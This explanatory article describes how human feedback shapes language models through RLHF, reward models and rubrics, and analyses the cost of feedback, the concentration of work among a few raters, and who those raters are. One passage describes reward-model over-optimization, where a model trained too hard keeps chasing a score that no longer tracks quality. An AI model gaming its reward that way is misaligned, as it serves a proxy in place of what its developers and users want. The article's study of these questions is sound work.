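# Who corrects AI models when feedback is costly

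## How does human feedback change a model, and what does it cost?

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue a sentence, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore adjust it in a second stage, post-training. Much of that work relies on people, who compare two answers, try to provoke failures, or press a thumbs-down button. A feedback channel is any route by which a person's judgment can change a model.

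The best-known way to change a model with human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that people have preferred in the past. Raters, whom many papers call "annotators" or "labelers", judge outputs for training. Rating takes money, time, skill or access, and these are unevenly distributed, so a fairly small group can end up correcting a product that the general public uses. How much this matters depends on how widely one person's choice affects the model's behavior after training.

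### One comparison, step by step

Most later work follows a template from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the company's GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then compared different answers from the model.

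Suppose a customer asks a model for five ways to regain enthusiasm for their career. The model generates two answers, A with concrete steps and B with general encouragement. A rater reads both and picks A. The request, the two answers and the rater's choice are stored together as one item of preference data.

The developer now fits a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single number, the score r, for any answer. The fitting uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

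P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

In this formula, the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score. The formula does not account for who the rater was.

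Suppose the reward model at first gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.7. The formula then gives the rater's choice of A a probability of only 38%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 0.97, and training changes the reward model's parameters so that A's score rises relative to B's. Once A leads by a full point, the penalty is down to 0.31. Ouyang and colleagues repeated this over about 33,000 prompts. The finished reward model can score answers that no person has read, though not perfectly. In a test on the group's data, such models predicted about 72% of the choices of the raters they had learned from.

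In the last step the language model practices against the reward model. It receives a request and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a request x and an answer y, the algorithm tries to maximize

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer and π_start is the probability before this step began. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Developers need it because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains, a model that trains too hard against such a stand-in over-optimizes: the score keeps its appeal as a target after it has stopped tracking quality.

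The rater who picked A judged only one pair of answers about careers, but through the reward model, that choice slightly affects answers to requests the rater never saw. The combined effect of 40 people's choices was large. Raters preferred full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data but were hired through the same firms, had similar preferences.

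Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, scores answers with the language model's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model. Training puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the chosen answer in each pair scores higher than the rejected one.

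### The other channels

Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly so that developers can measure or correct the failure. Companies still pay for this work. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card, the testing and safety document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

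Ordinary users supply feedback too. Explicit feedback is a rating or a vote, such as a thumbs-up, while implicit feedback is what a company infers from what users say or do next. It is often unclear which of these signals companies use in training. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a ChatGPT screen that shows two answers and asks the user to pick one, and they presume that OpenAI trains on the result. Lambert, discussing such screens in general, cautions that some companies may use the votes only to compare models. The image generator Midjourney is a clearer case, since it shows several pictures for each request and the company trains on which one the user selects.

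Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each criterion has a positive or negative weight, an AI judge marks it 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. For example, a rubric for a physics question might give 5 points for naming the right law, 2 for working through the numbers and −2 for a common mistake. An answer that only names the law and makes the mistake earns 3. In practice, a language model often drafts the rubric as well.

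AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. Lambert estimates that a judgment costs less than a cent from a model and a dollar or more from a person. Anthropic's Constitutional AI made the idea widely known. In this method, people write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a model decides which of two answers better fits a given principle. Training then continues as in RLHF.

### What people still decide in 2026

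Much post-training now involves no preferences. A program can check whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests, and return the reward directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends these checks wherever a task allows them, because they cost almost nothing, return the same result every time and are hard to game when the check matches the goal. But the guide also notes that no program can establish whether an open-ended answer is helpful, so developers still use reward models trained on human preferences or labels for that.

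People's judgments now count most for the qualities that are hardest to specify: tone, emphasis, how much to explain, what makes advice good, and how to balance being helpful against being harmless. These qualities matter in a large share of requests. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' requests in 2022, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, against roughly 18% for classification and question answering. The mix will have changed since then, but a toast or a letter of condolence still has no single correct answer to check against. Rubrics bring some of these qualities closer to automatic checking, although someone still has to choose the criteria.

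The developers of the leading models have not disclosed how much of the remaining judgment comes from humans and how much from AI judges. Lambert thinks that human data has not been fully replaced and that companies treat it as a competitive advantage. Companies also buy human-written prompts and very hard tasks, which determine what a model trains on. Lambert notes that nobody has properly studied whether human preferences give finer control over a finished product.

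### What feedback costs, and who pays

Developers bear most of the financial cost. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as a smaller one, and estimates that doing the job well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Money alone may not be enough, because the firms that organize raters are short of capacity and favor customers with big budgets or famous names. This shuts out new companies and academic groups, many of which instead use AI feedback or a reward model that somebody else has trained. Those that use somebody else's reward model also adopt the judgments of the raters behind it, usually without knowing who those raters were.

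Feedback takes **time** from both developers and the people who give it. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one, so preference data becomes less useful as the model changes. A typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and developers have to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. People who cannot work that way are presumably less likely to take part, though this is inferred from the schedule, not measured. Rating an answer takes an ordinary user little more than a few moments, but the user gets little back directly, which favors people with time to spare or a strong reason to complain.

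**Expertise** takes participants years to acquire, and developers have to find and test people who have it. Ouyang and colleagues chose their training raters with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted potentially harmful text. They then trained the raters, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Lodoen and Orchard, drawing on earlier surveys, report that researchers typically prefer raters with a minimum level of education, and that Anthropic selected for strong writing. These filters are meant to prevent careless labels, which make a model worse. They also exclude people who know a subject from experience but lack the credential or the polished prose. Language can exclude people too. More than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was in English.

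**Access to the model** limits what a person can correct. Anyone can open a chatbot, but companies control who sees a model before release or without its safeguards. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and had outside evaluators examine different versions, some with harmlessness training and some without. It released Mythos 5.1, the version with some safeguards relaxed, only to vetted people and organizations. The company pays to run these arrangements and bears the risk of misuse. Outsiders have to apply and prove who they are, and those the company neither invites nor approves cannot probe these versions at all. There are good security reasons for this, at least where the model could help someone build a weapon, but it still puts independent critics with no ties to the company at a disadvantage.

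**Distress** falls almost entirely on the participant. The InstructGPT raters had to mark whether outputs contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or encouraged abuse, terrorism or self-harm, which required reading them. Red-teamers go further and try to produce such material. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that follow its wellness standards for crowd workers, and leaves the details to its procurement contracts. The work is likely to drive away people who find the material hardest to bear. Some of them may belong to the groups the abuse targets, so the pool may lose raters who would recognize it best.

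### Instructions, judgments and combination

People can influence a model through feedback by writing the instructions, giving the judgments, or deciding how to combine them. Different people usually do these jobs, and the five costs above fall mainly on those who give the judgments.

The people who write raters' instructions decide what the raters judge. Early in the InstructGPT project, raters marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violence. They also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first if goals conflicted when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same raters could therefore reward an answer in one phase and mark it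 down in the other. People who write a rubric or a constitution have this kind of influence too.

Who judges matters wherever the instructions are open to interpretation. Even after screening and training, the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the result of the rest depended on which rater received the item.

Combination is the least visible of the three. Each InstructGPT rater ranked between four and nine answers at a time, producing 6 to 36 pairs, and the researchers averaged over the pairs so that a long ranking would not count for more than a short one. They also capped the number of prompts from any one customer at 200. Other projects, Lambert notes, have let raters express a strength of preference on an eight-point scale and then reduced it to a win or loss for training. Each of these choices changes how much one person's input counts. In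 *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that the organization building an application must be accountable for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. Developers have not always published what outsiders would need to check this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections gave no figures for agreement among raters, although the method assumes that their judgments can sensibly be pooled.

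Hiring more raters lets more people judge a model's outputs, but a handful of employees can still write the instructions and decide how the ratings are used in training. AI feedback concentrates influence further because it removes most of the human judges and keeps the people who wrote the principles. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". That group includes the researchers because they told the raters what to look for.

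## Why do a few people supply most of the feedback?

OpenAI hired only about 40 people to correct InstructGPT. A group that small can form without anyone planning it, because each person decides whether giving feedback is worth the trouble and the developer decides how many people are worth hiring. Both decisions tend to leave most of the work to a few people.

### Why most people stay out

A person contributes feedback when

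w + D + p·B > C

Here w is the pay, D is the satisfaction of taking part, and C is the time, effort and distress involved. B is how much the person would value a change in the model, and p is the probability that their contribution causes that change.

Economists use nearly the same rule, without the term for pay, to explain why people vote. The difficulty is that p, the chance that one vote decides the result, is tiny in a large election. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, cite an estimate that a single vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Under the rule, hardly anyone should vote at those odds, yet millions do. Theorists therefore added D, the satisfaction a person gets from voting whatever the result.

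One comparison among tens of thousands changes a model very little, so pay and interest probably motivate raters more than any hope of influence. If a platform pays $18 for an hour of rating, someone whose next-best use of that hour is worth $12 will accept, while someone who could earn $50 will refuse unless they find the work very interesting. Chatbot users get no pay, so they will give feedback only if satisfaction or concern for the outcome is enough to justify the effort.

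Voters decide whether to take part once per election, whereas raters decide again for every task. Someone who finds the pay well worth the time and effort may therefore work for weeks, while someone who finds it barely worthwhile may stop after an hour. Learning the instructions and passing the entry test also take the same effort whether a person then rates ten answers or ten thousand, which favors people who intend to do a lot.

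### When does low participation distort the result?

Low participation does not necessarily skew feedback. Kaplow and Kominers show that if people's costs and satisfaction are unrelated to their preferences, those who turn out have the same mix of preferences as the whole population, however few they are. If the two are related, any skew is possible. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like brief answers and half like detailed ones. If 2% of each group leaves feedback, the feedback is split evenly. If 1% of the first group and 4% of the second leave feedback, 80% of it comes from people who like detail. In some of Kaplow and Kominers's examples, voters become more representative as turnout falls, so turnout alone is a poor guide to how representative the participants are.

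There is reason to expect skewed participation when people take part to change the outcome. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models a meeting that anyone may attend at a cost and that settles on a compromise among those present. Suppose ten people attend and the compromise is the average of their positions. If someone nine points from the average stays home, the average moves by a full point, but if someone one point away stays home, it moves by only about a tenth of a point. Moderates therefore have little reason to attend, and the participants are few and extreme. As the population grows, the share that attends falls toward zero, because each person has less effect on the average. A later reply, also called *Meetings with Costly Participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2004), corrects an example in the paper and finds that moderates stay away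 in the corrected version too.

The model fits at least one real case. *Meetings with Costly Participation* (Turner and Weninger, 2005) examined public meetings on the regulation of a US clam fishery. Firms that wanted extreme policies were much more likely to attend than firms that wanted moderate ones. Larger firms, more influential firms and firms closer to the meetings also attended more. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably an unpaid user who writes a long complaint, since a paid rater does not need strong views to take part.

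Cost can also improve the outcome of a vote. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan 2012) considers an electorate in which 90% mildly prefer one candidate and 10% prefer the other at least nine times as strongly. If voting is free or compulsory, the majority wins. If it is voluntary and costly, the minority turns out at at least nine times the majority's rate, and in a large election its candidate wins. On this view, a small obstacle in front of a feedback button screens out people who hardly care. But the argument requires people to vote in order to affect the outcome, and Kaplow and Kominers point out that even a little satisfaction from voting itself brings in so many other voters that the effect disappears. The published version of the paper (Krishna and Morgan 2015) sets out conditions that guarantee the result and shows that it can fail without them. Paid rating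 does not meet the requirement about motive, since willingness to work for $18 an hour is weak evidence of how much a person cares which answer wins.

Pay brings in people with mild opinions. Osborne and colleagues report that perhaps 6,000 of about 30,000 eligible citizens attended the assembly in ancient Athens, and that the city later introduced a payment of roughly a day's wage to improve attendance. *Is Mandatory Voting Better than Voluntary Voting?* (Krasa and Polborn, 2005) presents a model in which turnout in large elections is generally too low and a suitable subsidy can correct it very cheaply. Making voting easier also changes who participates. When Swiss cantons introduced postal voting, turnout rose and the average education of voters fell, according to *The Effects of Voting Costs on the Democratic Process and Public Finances* (Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer, 2015). An AI developer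 that made rating easier could expect a similar change in its pool of raters, unless its entry test screened out the newcomers.

### What does one more rater cost?

The developer has its own reasons to keep the pool small. It pays to recruit, test and train each rater, and then pays for each label, meaning one recorded judgment. With N raters and L labels, the total is

cost = F·N + c·L

where F is the fixed cost per rater and c is the price of a label. The following figures are invented for illustration, with F at $200 and c at $1.

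| Raters | Cost of 10,000 labels | Cost of 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $14,000 | $1,004,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | $1,020,000 |
| 500 | $110,000 | $1,100,000 |

For 10,000 labels, the pool of 500 costs almost eight times as much as the pool of 20. Each of the 500 raters judges only 20 items, so the developer spends $200 preparing each one to do $20 of work. For a million labels, the larger pool costs less than 10% more. On these numbers, fixed costs are a serious obstacle for academic groups and small companies, but they do little to justify a small pool when a developer buys labels by the million.

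A developer can also save money by vetting only the people who work most. Suppose that 100 people have signed up, that 20 of them will produce 8,000 of the 10,000 labels, and that vetting costs $200 per person. Vetting those 20 costs $4,000, or 50 cents per label. Vetting the other 80 costs $16,000, or $8 for each of their 2,000 labels. If the developer then gives the vetted people more work, they supply an even larger share of the labels.

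Outsiders can rarely replace these invented figures with real ones. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human labeling tasks from research papers on language technology. The papers reported how people were recruited for about 90% of the tasks, but reported whether people were trained for only 18.7% of them, and often left out pay. The study's own costs suggest how expensive skilled judgment can be. To check the extraction, the researchers spent about €6,300 of staff time labeling 72 tasks by hand, or nearly €90 per task.

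### Counting raters by their share of the data

A headcount hides how unevenly people contribute. The effective number of raters corrects for this:

N_eff = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

where s₁ is the first rater's share of the data, s₂ the second's, and so on. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two labels drawn at random come from the same person. If everyone contributes equally, the effective number equals the headcount.

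In a hypothetical pool of 100 people, 20 supply 80% of the labels and the other 80 supply the rest, with the work split evenly within each group. Each of the 20 supplies 4% of the labels, and each of the 80 supplies 0.25%. The squares of these shares add up to 20 × 0.04² + 80 × 0.0025² = 0.0325, and one divided by that is about 31. By this measure, the pool is as concentrated as one of 31 people who all do the same amount.

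Whether 31 is too few depends on what the developer wants to learn. Suppose people differ in how often they prefer the longer of two answers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the developer had recruited this pool at random from the public, its average would typically miss the public's by about 1.8 points. The average of a hundred people who contributed equally would typically miss by 1 point. The difference is modest, but buying more labels from the same people would not reduce it.

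Small groups are more likely to go unrepresented. If a minority makes up 3% of the public, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 busiest raters belongs to it. These calculations also assume random recruitment. If a developer hires from a narrow population, adding more people from that population does not remove the bias they share.

### Anthropic's raters in 2022

The best-documented example from a major AI company dates from 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) describes how Anthropic collected preference data for an early assistant. Workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

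Anthropic began with US workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers had also tried the general and international workforce, and judged from spot-checks that the quality was considerably lower, though they made no systematic comparison. They then picked out the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had together produced about 80% of the data so far. With that split, the effective number of raters is at most about 31, however many other people contributed, and it is lower if the 20 did unequal amounts.

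The researchers reviewed only these prolific workers and chose whom to keep by the sophistication and variety of their conversations. They guessed that good writers would also be better judges of answers, and writing was much easier to check than judgment. But this meant that only workers who were both prolific and good writers could join the preferred group. The researchers did not select for agreement with the company's own view of a good answer. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

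The preferred group later grew to around 30 people. About half came from Upwork, a freelancing site where Anthropic could pay by the hour, and the rest came from Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, roughly four to six times as many per person as the Upwork workers. Bai and colleagues explain that the Mechanical Turk workers opted into more work and that their pay rewarded quicker conversations. The method of payment can therefore lead some people to supply far more of the data than others, even when all of them have passed the same vetting.

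### Are volunteers any less concentrated?

Contributions are unequal even when there are no hiring costs. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, relies on volunteers who write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analyzed about 213 million ratings from a June 2026 data release. The most active 10% of raters gave 61.5% of the ratings, and the top 1% gave 23.1%. The average rater in the top 1% gave about 4,600 ratings, compared with about 85 for the average rater in the bottom 90%. The analysis left out anyone with fewer than ten ratings, so the full population is even more unequal.

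In absolute terms, however, this pool is far broader than Anthropic's. It has more than a million raters, and their effective number could be as high as about 150,000 given the published shares. For that number to be as low as 31, at least one person would have to have given more than 3% of all the ratings, or nearly 7 million.

Community Notes also combines ratings in a way that ordinary reward-model training does not. It predicts each rating as

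rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

where μ is an overall average, i_u reflects how generous rater u is, and i_n reflects how helpful people find note n regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints by the note's position, so it is positive when they are on the same side. X bases publication mainly on i_n. If one side loves a note and the other rejects it, the model attributes most of the praise to shared viewpoint, and the note stays hidden. This makes it hard for a busy faction to publish a note just by rating a lot.

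The standard reward model does not account for who made each comparison, so someone who supplies 4% of the comparisons supplies 4% of its training examples, whether or not anyone with different views agrees. A preference label can also change a model's answers to requests the rater never saw, whereas a rating on Community Notes mainly affects one note. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that heavy raters may still have too much influence on Community Notes, because they help determine the scale used to measure viewpoints.

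### More recent preference datasets

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset that keeps each rater's choices separate. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so no rater supplied more than about a tenth of the judgments on any of them. But the same few people could still have judged many of these prompts.

The same paper describes two older datasets that contain only merged preferences and relied heavily on small groups of raters. It reports that Anthropic's data eventually came from 115 people, but 28 of them supplied most of the labels. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had 28 raters in total for about 170,000 pairs of answers, or around 6,000 pairs each.

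### Is a small pool better at the job?

Besides saving money, a small pool lets raters improve with practice, and a developer can talk more closely with 30 raters than with 3,000. Anthropic's researchers talked with their preferred workers every day in a shared chat room, where they discussed difficult cases and gave guidance, and the workers reported bugs. In the last phase of the project, the company was also retraining its model roughly once a week, which is easier with a standing group that already knows the task.

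Quality control is also easier with fewer raters, because a developer needs many labels from each person to tell whether that person is careful. If a rater's true rate of agreement with a set of checked answers is 65%, the rate measured after 20 labels will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, which is too much to separate a good rater from a poor one. After 500 labels, the error is about 2 points. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a preference dataset with a large pool of raters, most of those who appeared extremely unreliable had labeled too few examples for a stable estimate.

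But a small pool does not guarantee consistent work. The same paper found that quality varied markedly within the small group of raters behind HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, and concluded that developers should not give all raters equal weight, even in a curated team. Agreement between raters can also be a misleading test of quality. When Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations, people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower scores because the choice between two answers was harder.

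A small pool of raters therefore suits some judgments better than others. Practice and consistency help raters spot factual errors. But two careful people can disagree about which condolence letter is kinder, and a developer that removes raters for unusual answers may lose legitimate opinions along with careless ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the number of raters, and whether to drop those who give too many unexpected responses, among the choices every developer must make. It finds that technical reports often justify such choices only in part, or not at all.

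## Who are the raters?

Few developers have described the people who rate their models, and most published descriptions are several years old. The two fullest accounts of paid raters date from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the contractors who trained InstructGPT, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al.) describes the raters behind Sparrow, a research chatbot from DeepMind.

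Two other papers describe volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open project in which unpaid contributors wrote, rated and ranked chatbot conversations. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of requests and answers in languages poorly covered by most AI datasets. Aya's volunteers wrote and edited example answers as well as rating them, but they faced the same kinds of demands as people who only rate.

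| | InstructGPT | Sparrow | OpenAssistant | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | About 40 contractors | Paid online participants | Over 13,500 volunteers | 2,997 registered volunteers |
| Basis of the figures | 19 survey answers | Percentages without a headcount | 270 survey answers | Registration form |
| Country | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, seven others 5% each | All UK residents | – | 119 countries; India largest, at 12% |
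| Sex | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other | 45% male, 54% female, 1% genderqueer or nonconforming | 89% male | 68% male, 29% female |
| Age | 74% under 35 | 48% under 35 | Median 26 | Over two-thirds aged 18–35 |
| Ethnicity | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% white, 16% Latinx, 11% Black, 5% East Asian (answers overlap) | 81% white, 5% mixed, 4% South Asian, 2% or less for each other group | – | – |
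| Education | 89% had a degree | All had a degree; 34% had a postgraduate one | Varied widely | – |

### How reliable are these figures?

The InstructGPT percentages look more precise than they are. The survey was voluntary, and the published figures for sex and nationality correspond to 18 answers, eight of them from women. If the pool had exactly 40 members, women could have made up 20% to 75% of it, and between 3 and 25 members could have been American, depending on who didn't answer.

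Another problem with the ethnicity figures is that the published list of options includes "Southeast Asian" but not "South Asian", although four Bangladeshis and an Indian took part. Ten people chose "Southeast Asian", but only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality, so some of the others were probably South Asians who picked the nearest option.

The OpenAssistant survey reached about 2% of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues announced it on the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and warn that this favored people who were active there at the time. Later in the paper, they write that 89.1% of "the annotators" were male, but the survey can't establish that figure for all the volunteers. A heavy male majority is plausible, though, because the project grew out of the open-source software community. *Pots of Gold at the End of the Rainbow* (2021), a survey of 193 contributors to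 open-source software, found that 85.5% were men and 8.3% women.

Aya's figures are more reliable because they come from participants' registration forms. But the project's two main papers differ on the number of countries. Singh and colleagues count 119, while *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) gives 110 for the same 2,997 participants.

All four sets of figures count people, not how much work each person did. If 30% of a pool are women and the average man contributes twice as much as the average woman, women supply only about 18% of the data. This matters most for the two volunteer projects, where a few very active users supplied much of the material. In Aya, one or two frequent contributors dominated some languages.

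### Unrepresentative of whom?

Whether a pool is representative depends on the population it is meant to represent. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, about 82% of residents were white, so Sparrow's raters closely resembled the local population in that respect. But they were better educated, because Glaese and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree, while about a third of people aged 16 and over in the census had a higher-education qualification. A pool drawn entirely from one country is also unrepresentative of everyone who might use a chatbot.

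InstructGPT's raters were more international, but this is weak evidence about OpenAI's raters in general. For an earlier project on summarizing text, the company surveyed 21 of its raters, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that they were more likely to be white and American. In the InstructGPT survey two years later, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups among respondents. When a pool has only a few dozen people, a new hiring firm or project can change its makeup completely.

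Demographic figures also leave out how a developer chose among the applicants. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, hoping to build a team that could collectively recognize it across many areas. They also had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then compared the results with their own judgments. They aimed for about 75% agreement on both tests but did not apply the cutoff rigidly. Candidates who disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good answer were less likely to be hired, whatever their nationality, so raters from many countries could still have fairly similar tastes.

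An unrepresentative pool of raters may be acceptable if their job is to apply the developer's standards, because it is then a problem only if they misapply them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts this use of raters, as an extension of the designers' own judgment, with projects that treat raters' judgments as evidence about a question. In those projects, an unrepresentative pool can be a problem if people outside it would have noticed something that its members missed. The paper places Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, whom the company did not select for agreement, in this second group. It also places Sparrow there, because DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice.

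### Who can afford to work for free?

The two paid pools had similar numbers of men and women, at least among those counted, but men clearly outnumbered women in the volunteer pools. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference. OpenAssistant spread through communities of programmers and AI enthusiasts, while the paid projects recruited through freelancing sites, data-work firms and crowdsourcing platforms.

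Free time probably matters too. OpenAssistant's volunteers earned points and leaderboard places for tasks that could include writing the assistant's side of a conversation, which often required outside research. Someone who needs another paid shift can't work for points the way a student or a salaried programmer with free evenings can. In most countries women also do more of the unpaid housework and care, which leaves them less time for projects like this. Neither project tested these explanations, and the low median age at OpenAssistant may simply reflect who uses Discord.

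More than 95% of the OpenAssistant volunteers surveyed were glad to have contributed, and 62% found the tasks enjoyable. This fits the earlier point that satisfaction can make up for the lack of pay. But the survey could not show how many people had tried a task, disliked it and left.

Volunteer projects can still reach people whom commercial projects overlook. Aya's organizers initially focused on 101 languages, of which 42 were European and 14 African. Yet African languages received 27.4% of contributions and Asian languages 58.8%, while European, Latin American and other languages together received 13.8%. Singh and colleagues suggest possible reasons for such differences, including what else people could do with their time, cultural beliefs about sharing data, and a belief that current technology serves their language badly. If the last reason is important, poor service can motivate people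 to contribute.

Of the 101 languages on the original list, 64 made it into the finished dataset and 37 received too few contributions. The dataset also includes Wolof, a West African language that was not on the list but attracted many contributions. Coverage was also uneven within languages. The Malay data had no contributions in several widely spoken regional dialects, and Singh and colleagues caution that French examples might contain a lot about France and little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

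Small design decisions and publicity affected who contributed to these projects and in which languages. Aya at first required a Discord account, which excluded some people in countries where Discord is unavailable or little used, so the organizers added Google accounts as an alternative. They also supported phones, which accounted for 46% of use. At OpenAssistant, English was the most common language because the project began among English speakers. Spanish came second because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community promoted the project.

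### From crowdworkers to professionals

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies began to hire far more people with professional credentials. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) says they did so because models trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable at real work. Software was an exception because it could be checked automatically. Where no automatic checks exist, as in financial analysis and advertising copy, companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria.

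The feature follows a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who lost marketing work to AI and then joined a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data. Hundreds of people worked on it. They wrote requests that a user might make, composed an ideal answer to each, and then listed everything that made the answer ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

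Raters who write grading criteria have a kind of influence that once belonged mainly to the developer's own staff. A crowdworker who chooses between two answers adds one comparison to a dataset, whereas a lawyer who writes 15 criteria for a question about a contract can determine the reward for every answer the model gives to that question.

Older kinds of rating continue alongside this work. Katya's next assignment was to judge conversations between a chatbot and real users, including how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. Experts still make up only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg.

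Raters with professional credentials are not necessarily typical of their professions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a difficult job market. As the reasoning about costs would predict, the pool probably leans toward qualified people who have too little other work. It is unknown whether they would write different criteria from their busier colleagues.

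Unpredictable schedules narrow the pool further. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and then canceled it. Her second offer arrived on a Sunday evening. The introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Someone with small children or a regular job would have found that much harder.

### How many people do this work, and what does it pay?

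Nobody has published a reliable count of the whole workforce. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a republished New York Times story. The 凤凰网 feature gives the company's figure as about 30,000 professionals a week. If the 30,000 is a weekly count, the average contractor earns roughly $930 a week.

Mercor also claims to have more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If both figures are right, fewer than 1% of them are working at a given time. The number with paid work is more informative than the size of the network, because Mercor benefits from making its network sound large and signing up takes little effort.

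Investors are still putting money into the business. Mercor was valued at $10 billion in 2025. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), the company's chief executive, announced new funding in November 2026 that doubled the valuation. Foody argues that demand for specialist knowledge rises as models improve, a view that would also appeal to the company's investors.

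Advertised pay varies widely by field. PYMNTS lists $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms recruit specialized professionals at $100 an hour or more. The writing job that first led Katya to Mercor offered $45 and up.

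The top rates are probably unusual. At $400 an hour, a contractor would earn the weekly average for Mercor contractors in less than two and a half hours. Advertised rates are also what a platform offers the people it most wants, and they don't show how many hours those people will get.

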